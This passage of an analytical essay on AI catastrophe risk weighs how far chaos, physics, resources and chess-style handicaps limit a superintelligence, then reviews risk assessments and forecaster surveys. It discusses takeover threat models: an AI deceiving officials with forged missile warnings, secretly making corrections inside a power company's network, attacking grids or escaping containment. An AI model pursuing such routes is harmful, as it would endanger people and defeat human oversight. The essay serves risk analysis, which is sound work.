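Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence, but they have doubts about it too. Developers would have to recognise that a new model was dangerous, which could be hard because some abilities have appeared unexpectedly. They would also have to cooperate, but none of the leading companies joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023. These practical reasons for pessimism don't depend on what a superintelligence could do.

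Lee uses an example from the Second World War to argue that intelligence should be distinguished from power. Physicists such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped create the atomic bomb, and the mathematician Alan Turing helped break German codes. None of them gained much political power. Their ideas worked only because governments supplied enormous resources, including more than 100,000 workers for the bomb. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill easily stayed in charge of people cleverer than they were.

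The example is less reassuring than it seems, because Fermi and Turing weren't trying to seize power. They were also individuals, while a single AI, as a reader of Patel's essay pointed out, is already a kind of collective because it can copy itself and share what it learns. And the differences in intelligence among humans are fairly small compared with the gap Yudkowsky and Soares imagine between humans and AI.

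Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large that gap would be and how quickly it would open. Lee expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly more intelligent than the cleverest people, and rivals to catch up within months. Yudkowsky and Soares think there will be a sharp difference between AIs too weak to kill everyone and the first one that can, so safety methods tested on the weaker ones will have to work on the stronger one the first time. Kraus finds that they don't make clear why they expect such a sharp difference. If the gap opened gradually, people would see some of the AI's unexpected strategies while they could still recover from them.

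## What physics and unpredictability rule out

An AI would still have to obey the laws of physics, however far it surpassed humans. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson ask what would limit a mind with unlimited memory and computing power. Such a mind couldn't do much better than humans at tic-tac-toe, because the game is too easy. Other tasks, most clearly predicting a chaotic system far ahead, are so hard that no amount of thinking makes anyone good at them.

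### Twelve bounces of a pinball

A system is *chaotic* if small errors in what you know about it grow exponentially. Heninger worked through an example for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and a ball bounces between them without losing speed. Each disk has a radius (R) of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them (L) are 5 centimetres.

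Suppose the ball's path is a tiny distance d to one side of where you think it is. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets the surface at an angle that differs from your prediction by at least d/R. The bounce doubles that error in the ball's direction. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, the error in its position is at least

(2L/R) × d = 5d

Each bounce multiplies the error by five again. If it starts at the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it is

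10⁻¹⁰ m × 5¹² ≈ 0.024 m, or 2.4 centimetres

That is more than a disk's radius, so a ball you expected to hit the middle of a disk might miss it completely.

Better instruments help little. An error of a thousandth of a millimetre takes about six bounces to reach the same size, so measuring 10,000 times more precisely only doubles the number of bounces you can predict. Heninger treats the width of an atom as the limit of precision. For something as heavy as a pinball, the limit set by quantum mechanics alone is roughly ten million times smaller than that, but reaching it would add only about ten bounces.

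### Weather, earthquakes and eruptions

The weather is chaotic. Heninger and Johnson write that beyond about ten days, detailed simulations predict it less accurately than a guess based on past weather at the same place. An AI therefore couldn't build a plan around a particular storm a year ahead.

Averages can be predictable even when single events are not. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. The warming from a greenhouse gas is a change in averages, so chaos would not stop an AI from working out roughly how much warming a large release would cause.

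There is much less reason to think that chaos limits prediction underground. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), the mantle, the hot rock beneath the crust, may churn chaotically, but an error there probably takes at least 100,000 years to grow by a factor of 2.7, which is about 0.1% in a century. Chaos in the mantle therefore can't explain why nobody predicts earthquakes. More likely reasons are that instruments can't measure the inside of a fault well, and that centuries of slow movement end in a sudden break. Chaos within faults may contribute, since simple models made of blocks that springs drag along a surface can behave chaotically. For now, ignorance is the better explanation, because nobody has shown how much chaos limits forecasts for real faults.

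Much of the uncertainty about eruptions also comes from ignorance. Volcanoes usually show warning signs, such as swelling ground or swarms of small earthquakes, and better instruments could make forecasts more precise.

Chaos would limit any AI's ability to predict events. Missing data is a limit only until someone collects it, which could take a long time for a fault several kilometres underground.

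### Predicting people

AI Impacts describes stories in which an AI on a sealed computer says something to its operator, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone, and the chain of events ends with tiny factories that kill everyone. To plan this, the AI would have to predict every step, including what several people would think. Some networks of neurons are chaotic over less than a second, so even a perfect simulation of a brain might soon behave differently from the original.

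This is a good objection to plans that depend on one person's exact response. AI Impacts also suggests that people may be harder to manipulate than many fear, but the evidence for that is weaker. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments changed people's opinions without simulating anyone's brain. Similarly, an AI might not know whether a particular officer would believe a forged warning, but it could have a good idea of how many officers in a hundred would.

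The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, because detailed prediction fails and everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people helped by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and chief executives may owe their jobs to other qualities, such as charm.

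### Steering instead of predicting

Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp instead of trying to predict a long series of bounces. This keeps the ball away from the parts of the board where its path is chaotic. Heninger thinks this shows that chaos limits how skilled a player can be. His critics think it shows the opposite, because an expert can keep scoring for hours without knowing where the ball would go if left alone.

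The critics are right on the arithmetic. Each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's position by about five, so predicting 100 bounces in advance would require knowing the starting position about 10⁷⁰ times more precisely than the final one. But suppose a machine can nudge the ball after every bounce and bring the error back to a thousandth of a millimetre. The error then never exceeds five thousandths of a millimetre, and the machine only has to predict one bounce ahead. Fusion researchers hold turbulent plasma in place in much the same way, with magnets that respond within a fraction of a second.

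However, control requires somebody to keep watching and acting. AI Impacts points out that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their interventions daily. A trigger suits an attacker because it is small and may need only one action, but in a chaotic system the attacker can't know where a single push will lead. A long series of corrections is more reliable but gives people many more chances to notice. An AI already inside a power company's network could make its corrections with little effort and perhaps secretly, but one trying to steer a hurricane would need ships or aircraft.

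A capable planner can also work around unpredictable events, for example by waiting for a drought instead of predicting one. Chaos therefore rules out some plans, but an AI could still have a good one.

### Chess without a queen

A lack of resources may also limit an advanced AI. One forum writer used chess to argue that even a superhuman player would lose if it started with a large enough disadvantage. AlphaZero has a rating of about 3500, and a pawn is worth roughly 200 rating points. A queen is worth about ten pawns, so without its queen AlphaZero should play like someone rated 1500. A grandmaster (the highest title in chess) rated 2500 would be 1,000 points ahead and, by the Elo formula, would have an expected score of 99.7%.

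An early experiment seemed to support this. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur rated about 1100 beat Stockfish in 90% of games when it started without its queen, but in only 2% when it started without a rook.

But Stockfish isn't designed for such games. A normal chess program assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so without a queen it rates every move as losing and picks one that delays defeat. Searching deeper can make this worse, as the grandmaster Larry Kaufman explains in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Kaufman helps run versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero, that play "at odds", with pieces missing.

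*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) presents a remedy. The program examines the opponent's possible replies only briefly, then fixes the probability it assigns to each one, including mistakes, while still searching its own moves in depth. The table gives the share of games it won against a fixed opponent when playing without a queen.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's method |
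|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Results against people improved quickly too. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the grandmaster David Navara beat a version of Leela that played without a knight in March 2024, winning six games, losing two and drawing two. Nine months later Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, won one game and lost six against a version trained for the handicap. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook. Without a queen, Leela drew a match against him of games lasting a minute or two each.

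Those were all fast games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slower games, in which strong club players and a few masters had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. Leela started each game without a rook and played up to 12 opponents at once, yet it won 18, drew eight and lost five. In each loss, its opponent's accuracy was at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

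In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) announced that Jeffery Xiong had won a 300-dollar prize for beating the chess engine at *blitz*, games of a few minutes a side. The engine gave up its queen in return for a knight. The prize was for the first titled player to come out ahead, and several grandmasters had failed before Xiong won 20 to 14.

A player now needs a blitz rating of nearly 2400 to break even against Leela when it plays without its queen. The forum estimate of 1500 was about 900 points too low for blitz, although a typical grandmaster should still win. The estimate may be closer for slow games. Without a rook, Leela performed at about 2900 in blitz but 2300 in the Jerusalem games. If its rating fell by the same 600 points in slow games without a queen, it would perform at around 1800, and a grandmaster should beat it comfortably. The forum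 writer's conclusion probably holds for slow chess, but the method was wrong, because how much a missing piece weakens the program depends on how well it exploits human mistakes and how long people have to avoid them.

The same may be true outside chess. Humanity's head start in money, weapons and land is probably worth less against an opponent that understands typical human errors, especially when people have to decide quickly. A missile warning that leaves ten minutes for a decision is like blitz chess, while a plan to make greenhouse gases for 20 years gives people far more time to think. But the Leela bots had played over a million games by December 2025, and could lose any of them without consequence. An AI could practise against simulated people, but it couldn't attack humanity a million times for practice.

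### What nature has already tried

People who feared the Large Hadron Collider thought it might create a black hole, or a form of matter that converts everything it touches. If they were right, an AI might only have to persuade physicists to run the wrong experiment. A short calculation shows how strong the physicists' reply about cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, really is. The energy available when one of them hits the Earth is roughly

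√(2 × E × mc²)

where E is the energy of the cosmic ray and mc² is the rest energy of the proton it hits, about 10⁹ electronvolts. To match the collider's design energy of 1.4 × 10¹³ electronvolts, a cosmic ray needs about 10¹⁷. The most energetic one on record had about 3 × 10²⁰, enough for a collision with more than 50 times the collider's energy. In 2008 a safety group at CERN, which runs the collider, estimated that nature had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's full research programmes on the Earth.

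Cosmic-ray collisions usually make products that fly straight through the planet, whereas a collider might make slow ones that stay inside it. Physicists answered that very dense stars would stop even the fast products, and those stars still exist.

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people would find themselves on a surviving planet whether disastrous collisions were common or rare. This is an *observer selection* effect. For a danger that would destroy one planet or star at a time, astronomers can avoid this effect by checking that other planets or stars are still there. That doesn't work for a disaster that spreads through space at nearly the speed of light, because nobody could see it coming.

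In a 2005 paper in *Nature*, the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this by using the date when the Earth formed. Suppose that a spreading disaster reached any given place once every 100 million years on average. A planet that formed a billion years before the Earth would have been e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to develop observers in time. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Using estimates of the ages of other planets, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural disasters able to destroy the Earth happen less than once in a billion years. Since colliders make far fewer of these collisions than nature does, their risk should be lower still.

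The argument covers only experiments that nature has already done. It offers no reassurance about an engineered virus, for example.

Similar reasoning puts a loose upper limit on the chance that a huge earthquake would trigger a supereruption. There have been five earthquakes of about magnitude 9 or more since 1950. At even five a century, there would have been over 1,200 since the last known supereruption, about 25,500 years ago, and none triggered another supereruption. If an event has never happened in n attempts, its chance per attempt is probably below 3/n, which here is about 1 in 400. However, an attacker could choose the place and time, so this limit applies less well to a well-aimed attempt than to random earthquakes.

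### Experiments, materials and time

Thinking can't replace a measurement that nobody has taken, such as the pressure in a deep magma chamber. Somebody would have to install a new instrument or run an experiment.

The limits on energy are firmer. To raise 1,000 cubic kilometres of Yellowstone's mush from 18% melt to 40%, an AI would have to melt about 220 cubic kilometres of crystals, or 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms. At roughly 300,000 joules per kilogram, this takes

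5.5 × 10¹⁴ × 3 × 10⁵ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁰ joules

That is about 40,000 megatons, perhaps 15 times the combined yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. Humanity uses that much energy in about three months, so a much larger civilisation might be able to supply it. But the heat would also have to spread through the rock. Heat takes roughly d²/κ to travel a distance d, where κ, the thermal diffusivity, is about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second for rock, so travelling one kilometre would take about 30,000 years. Rising magma carries heat much faster, but the AI would need a way to move the magma.

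### Ruled out, bounded and open

In the table, "ruled out" means well-tested physics or direct measurement leaves no realistic way for the route to work. "Bounded" means the route could work in principle, but only within known limits on its size, speed or frequency. "Open" means nobody has found a limit that would prevent it.

| Route | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tipping the Earth's axis with a bomb | Ruled out | The equatorial bulge steadies it |
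| A supereruption at Yellowstone now, from a small push | Ruled out | Too little melt, and far too much heat needed |
| One tiny nudge with effects planned through months of weather or conversation | Ruled out | Errors grow too fast |
| A supereruption at a volcano that is nearly ready | Bounded | Such volcanoes are very rare |
| A magnitude 9 earthquake | Bounded | It needs a suitable fault, and most damage is regional |
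| Steering a large asteroid | Bounded | It takes years of visible work |
| Greenhouse gases or waste heat | Bounded | They need an enormous industry |
| Termination shock | Bounded | It can release only the warming that people have hidden |
| A particle accelerator disaster | Bounded | Nature has run the same collisions |
| Nuclear war through a false warning or deception | Open | It depends on human decisions |
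| Attacks on many power grids at once | Open | Nobody knows what flaws the grids share |
| An accumulation of smaller disruptions | Open | Nobody has measured the thresholds |
| A strategy based on undiscovered facts | Open | Nobody can list the possibilities |

A route that physics doesn't rule out may still be unlikely. No law of physics prevents a president from believing a forgery and starting a nuclear war, for example, but most forgeries would probably fail. A strategy that people wouldn't recognise even if they saw the plan (strong uncontainability) would still need energy, materials and time, which gives people something to watch for.

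New evidence could change the classification of some of these routes. If a survey found a large body of eruptible magma under Yellowstone, a supereruption there would become bounded instead of ruled out. If power companies showed that their grids had no important software in common, an attack on all of them at once would also become bounded.

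## How risk assessments count these routes

Even with a complete list of open routes, a government would need estimates of how likely each one is to decide how much to spend on it. Researchers make these estimates in two ways. Some list the routes, study each one and compare or add up the results. Others ask what would have to be true for AI to cause a catastrophe by any means. A list is more useful for choosing safeguards, but it leaves out routes nobody has thought of.

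### Six hazards in one assessment

In 2022 the US Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to assess the risks of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years. They commissioned RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It assesses each hazard on the same points, including what causes it, how bad it could be and how good the evidence is.

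Probability estimates for these hazards vary enormously in quality. For a supereruption, the geological record implies a chance of about 6.7 in 100,000 a year, or 0.2% over 30 years. For a nuclear war this century, Willis and colleagues found estimates from negligible to more than 80%. They gave no figure for an AI catastrophe, calling its likelihood "deeply uncertain" because it depends on what people decide to do and there is little data or rigorous modelling. They also decided against comparing the six hazards mainly by probability, which they thought would obscure more than it clarified. This seems sensible, since a chart of the probabilities wouldn't show which were based on geological evidence and which on guesswork.

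Willis and colleagues assessed AI both as a hazard and as something that makes other hazards worse. They thought it could amplify the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They also thought it could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, or leave humans without power over their own affairs. Their summary of what AI could amplify does not mention the other two hazards, asteroids and supervolcanoes.

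Counting AI both as a hazard and as a cause of other hazards can count the same risk twice. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1%, and AI would be the cause in a fifth of those cases. If an analyst puts the total risk from AI at 0.5%, including the wars it causes, then adding the two figures gives 1.5%, which counts the 0.2% chance of a nuclear war caused by AI twice. The correct total is 1.3%. Willis and colleagues avoid the problem by not adding the hazards up, but anyone who adds published figures for AI and nuclear war needs to check for it.

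Their treatment of recovery is less convincing because it is too pessimistic about indirect routes. They sort safeguards into those that prevent an event, interrupt it, limit the damage or help people recover. A country could prepare for a solar storm, for example, by shielding its electronics and storing spare transformers and food for the recovery. But their summary marks recovery as not applicable to AI, because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. Spare transformers would be just as useful after an AI had wrecked a grid as after a solar storm, and stored food would help in a famine whatever its cause.

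Willis and colleagues recommend that governments keep scanning for new hazards outside the six. This is good advice, but it doesn't quantify the risk from hazards not yet identified.

### A fault tree for any method of destruction

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, started from the general conditions instead. They drew a fault tree in which a superintelligence causes a catastrophe only if all six of these are true:

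1. An AI that repeatedly improves itself could become superintelligent.
2. People build an AI capable of this.
3. Containment fails, and the AI gains enough of an advantage to take over the world.
4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on its goals.

The tree doesn't specify how the AI would do the damage. The six conditions are the same whether it uses a virus, a volcano or a strategy nobody has imagined, so Barrett and Baum didn't need to list methods of destruction. They did need to list types of AI and ways safety measures could fail, and they included branches labelled "other" in those lists for anything they had missed.

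The price of this generality is that the tree covers only superintelligence. A nuclear war caused by faulty warning software would fall outside it.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because too many of the conditions were highly uncertain. The overall chance of catastrophe would be very sensitive to those probabilities. If each of the six conditions had a 50% chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. At 80% each, it would be about 26%.

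Even the shape of the tree is uncertain. Barrett and Baum describe four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI before it starts to improve itself, but they don't know whether one that works would be enough or whether developers would need all four. Suppose each has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others. If one is enough, the chance that this part of the defence fails is

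0.2⁴ = 0.16%

If all four have to work, it is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put numbers on a similar chain in 2021. His steps ran from whether people would be able to build powerful planning AIs by 2070, through whether safe ones would be much harder to build than unsafe ones, to whether the unsafe ones would permanently disempower humanity:

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

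He later raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. His chain, like Barrett and Baum's, has no separate step for the method of attack. The total is too low if the analyst forgets that some steps make later ones more likely, as is also true of RAND's four conditions for deliberate extinction.

### Classifying who intends to kill, and what could stop the damage

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) try to cover every way that AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. They use five categories: killing intended by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI, and killing that no one intended. An event that fits more than one category goes into the first that fits. A war counts as intentional even if the people who started it meant to kill only their enemies.

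Critch and Tsimerman wrote a story for each category. In the unintended case, robots take over the economy and the political system, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. In the story about states, rival countries program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when someone crosses a line, and each response sets off a larger one. This story resembles the nuclear routes, except that drones do the fighting.

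The five categories cover every case, but only because they sort events by intention. If an AI set off a volcano to kill people, that would count as intentional killing by AI, and if it did so by accident, that would count as unintended. The taxonomy doesn't indicate whether either could happen. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities and leave preventive measures for other work. They wanted to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and their stories are better suited to that than to estimating probabilities.

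Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, look more closely at the steps between a failure and its consequences. In their typical sequence, an AI takes a hazardous action, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, and the result is a catastrophe from which civilisation doesn't recover. A barrier at any essential step could break that sequence, but they warn that this doesn't establish that the overall risk is low, because other routes may avoid the barrier.

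Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the chance of extinction, but they do express the gap between AI's capabilities and people's capacity to control them as a subtraction. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the danger can grow even while safeguards improve, if AI improves faster.

For the International AI Safety Report 2026, an international group of more than 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviewed research on general-purpose AI. They grouped the risks into malicious use, which includes cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, which include loss of control; and wider effects on society. The report summarises evidence and disagreements but doesn't combine them into a probability of catastrophe. Because it covers general-purpose AI, a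 specialised program that misreads radar data would be outside its scope.

### Stories with insurers' estimates

Insurers already price disasters that have never happened. Under an American terrorism insurance programme, the government sends them a detailed description of an invented attack on a city and asks how much they would lose. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the same for AI catastrophes.

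One team would write a detailed story about a catastrophe, including the decisions that could have prevented it. A separate group of underwriters, the people who judge risks for insurers, would estimate how often such a catastrophe might happen and how much damage it would do. An agency would publish the combined estimate and commission another story. Separating the writers from the underwriters should make it harder for a writer's enthusiasm to raise the estimate.

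In the simplest version of their model, the expected loss per year is

λ × ξ

where λ is the expected number of events a year and ξ is the average loss from each. Suppose underwriters expect a certain kind of attack on power grids once in 500 years, with a loss of 2 trillion dollars. The expected loss is 4 billion dollars a year. An analyst who relied on past events might still have thought of this attack without any formal exercise. If the chance of that was 25%, the analyst's estimate would on average be too low by 75% of the expected loss, or 3 billion dollars a year.

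Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined and those nobody has imagined. Writing stories moves events from the third class to the second, and it should help correct the common assumption that the worst disaster on record is the worst that can happen. But the estimate still omits events that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed.

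The underwriters' numbers are also hard to check. The model allows for errors but assumes that they average out to zero, so asking more underwriters wouldn't help if they all had the same mistaken idea about how a president would respond to a forged warning. The method works especially poorly for extinction, because insurers have no records of it and no way to set a meaningful price. It would probably work better for blackouts and financial disruptions, where underwriters can at least compare the stories with real losses.

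| Assessment | What goes in | What comes out | Routes nobody has listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues | Evidence on six hazards | Comparable summaries, with frequencies where possible | Advice to keep looking |
| Barrett and Baum | Conditions for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence | A fault tree without numbers | Covered if they involve superintelligence |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Who, if anyone, intended to kill | Five categories, each with a story | Have a category but no estimate |
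| Carpenter and colleagues | Detailed stories and underwriters' judgements | Frequencies and losses | Left out until somebody imagines them |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Steps and barriers | Conditions to investigate, without a probability | May meet some of the same barriers |
| International AI Safety Report | Research on general-purpose AI | A review of the evidence | No estimate |

### What forecasters have said

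Forecasters can estimate a risk even when no model of it exists. The largest attempt to collect such estimates for several causes of extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts made forecasts and spent months in teams trying to change one another's minds. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

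These were the median estimates for extinction by 2100:

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

The two groups agreed about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, which have a long record, but their estimates for AI differed by a factor of eight, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap.

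The four causes in the table add up to about 0.47% for the superforecasters, less than half of their total, and about 4.6% for the experts, roughly three-quarters of theirs. The rest of each total could reflect causes that the organisers didn't list. It could also result from the method, because medians from separate questions don't have to add up.

The tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures are now mostly of historical interest. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. This should lower confidence in the groups' forecasts of AI risk, though it doesn't show how wrong they were about extinction.

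Later surveys have been less useful for comparing causes. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The researchers also rated their concern about particular scenarios, and 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. Because these ratings measure concern rather than probability, they don't show how much each scenario contributed to the 5%.

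A smaller project by the Forecasting Research Institute, published in 2024, brought together people worried about AI and sceptics. After long discussions, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The sceptics did expect AI to have large effects eventually, and much of the disagreement was about how quickly those effects would come and how well people would adapt.

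PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* describes a study that compared AI with pandemics, solar flares and supervolcanoes. The study concluded that AI probably poses the highest risk of the four but is also the hardest to predict, and that it may affect the other three hazards. Neither this study nor the surveys above divide the AI risk by route, such as a forged missile warning or a power grid failure, so they can't be used to check an estimate for one indirect route.

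### Adding a route that nobody has listed

Suppose two analysts study five routes, which might be a volcano, an asteroid, greenhouse gases, nuclear war and attacks on power grids. They agree that each has a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The analysts then add one term to cover all the routes that nobody has listed. Analyst A thinks the list is nearly complete and adds 0.1%. Analyst B thinks a superintelligence would probably find something better than any of the five and adds 5%.

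| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Five listed routes | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Unlisted routes | 0.1% | 5% |
| Total | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Total if every listed route is twice as likely | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| Total if every listed route is impossible | 0.1% | 5% |

B's total is about nine times A's, even though they agree about everything they have studied. More research on the five routes would do little to narrow this gap. Proof that all five were impossible would remove most of A's estimate but less than a tenth of B's. Someone who thinks like B therefore has little reason to be reassured by RAND's 2025 study of three routes to extinction, however good the study is.

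Published estimates differ in a similar way. In 2015 the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation listed twelve risks, including supervolcanoes, AI and, according to Common Dreams' *This is How the World Ends* (2015), a category for "uncertain risks". The foundation's report put the chance of the worst outcome from that category at 0.1% over a century. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gave unforeseen human-made risks a chance of 1 in 30, over 30 times as high. New Space Economy lists his other estimates, which include 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

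These figures cover all technologies, so they aren't estimates of unlisted AI routes, some of which would fall under Ord's 1 in 10 for AI. But the figures show how much careful people can differ about a category defined by what they don't know.

### Whether the unlisted term can be estimated

One approach is to see how much earlier risk assessments missed. A 1975 American study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen used fault trees to estimate that a nuclear reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's commercial reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and cores have melted in three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. An analyst might therefore multiply the risk from listed routes by three, raising the 0.5% in the example to 1.5%.

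This correction is unreliable even for reactors. Rasmussen's team studied American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. If the true rate were one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, there would still be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents. For superintelligence, there is no record from which to calculate a correction, and nobody has shown that a list of AI routes would be about as complete as a list of reactor faults.

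A second approach would use two teams. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In the same way, two teams could list possible routes without talking to each other. If one lists 20, the other lists 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated number of routes is

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different routes between them, so about five are missing. But this estimate works only if the teams think independently and every route is equally easy to think of. People who have read the same books will produce similar lists, so the estimate will be too low. A route that depends on undiscovered science wouldn't appear on either list. Even if the count were correct, we wouldn't know how likely the missing five were.

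Breaking the term into parts, as Barrett and Baum's tree does, is probably more useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence with dangerous goals exists this century. For the unlisted routes that require such an AI to add a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, the AI, if it exists, would need a 50% chance of succeeding through one of them. People can use evidence to argue about that 50%. An AI's need for electricity, spare parts and time is a reason to lower it, while plans that worked in tests after experts had dismissed them would be a reason to raise it.

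This doesn't produce a reliable estimate either, but it sets some limits. If someone thinks the chance of such an AI is only 1%, their estimate for these routes can't be higher than 1%. Unlisted accidents with ordinary AI have to be estimated separately, and the record of real incidents may eventually be long enough to help with that. Until then, an assessment should report the listed and unlisted risks separately, because a single total of 5.5% would hide that 5 percentage points came from a judgement about unlisted risks.

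### Which routes get attention

The same few hazards recur across the assessments. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers six that it describes as commonly discussed: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental harm; and geopolitical conflict. Carpenter and colleagues give four examples: disruption of transport and other infrastructure, failures of energy systems, new pathogens and military escalation. Nuclear war and infrastructure are therefore the indirect routes that get the most attention.

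Risk assessments give volcanoes almost no attention as an AI risk. Willis and colleagues devote a whole chapter to supervolcanoes but treat them as a natural hazard. None of Critch and Tsimerman's five stories involves a volcano. Stauffer and colleagues discuss both volcanic gases and AI but don't suggest that AI could cause an eruption. The Global Challenges Foundation included supervolcanoes in its list of risks in 2015, but the main articles in its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) cover AI, climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction and asteroids.

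A rough calculation suggests that the neglect is justified. There is about a 0.6% chance that a supereruption will happen naturally in the next century, and a trigger would probably need one of the few volcanoes already close to erupting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI wants to set one off, and a 10% chance that it succeeds if a suitable volcano exists:

0.006 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00006, or 0.006%

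That is the chance of a triggered supereruption, which most people would probably survive. Both 10% figures are invented and probably too high. Using the one-in-six chance of a magnitude 7 eruption instead gives about 0.17%, which is not negligible for a global catastrophe. But most of those eruptions would have happened within the century anyway, so the AI would mainly have changed when they happened.

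Volcanoes deserve attention even if AI-triggered eruptions receive little. Better monitoring and food reserves would help after a natural eruption, which is much more likely than a deliberate one. They would also help if an AI took advantage of a natural eruption to attack trade or banking. Assessors who study each hazard in isolation could easily miss that combination. Willis and colleagues include interactions between hazards among the main influences on future risk.

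The neglect of termination shock is harder to defend. Willis and colleagues' summary lists experimental geoengineering as a way to reduce climate risk. It might do so, but an AI could cause rapid warming by interrupting a large cooling programme. No such programme exists yet, but governments would have to consider this danger before they depended on one.

Bad advice from a trusted AI system also deserves more attention than it gets. It can contribute to nuclear war, excessive artificial cooling or a poor response to a famine, even if the system is neither superintelligent nor pursuing a hostile goal. An assessment organised by hazard would divide these cases among several chapters, although an independent check before leaders act on the advice could help in all of them.
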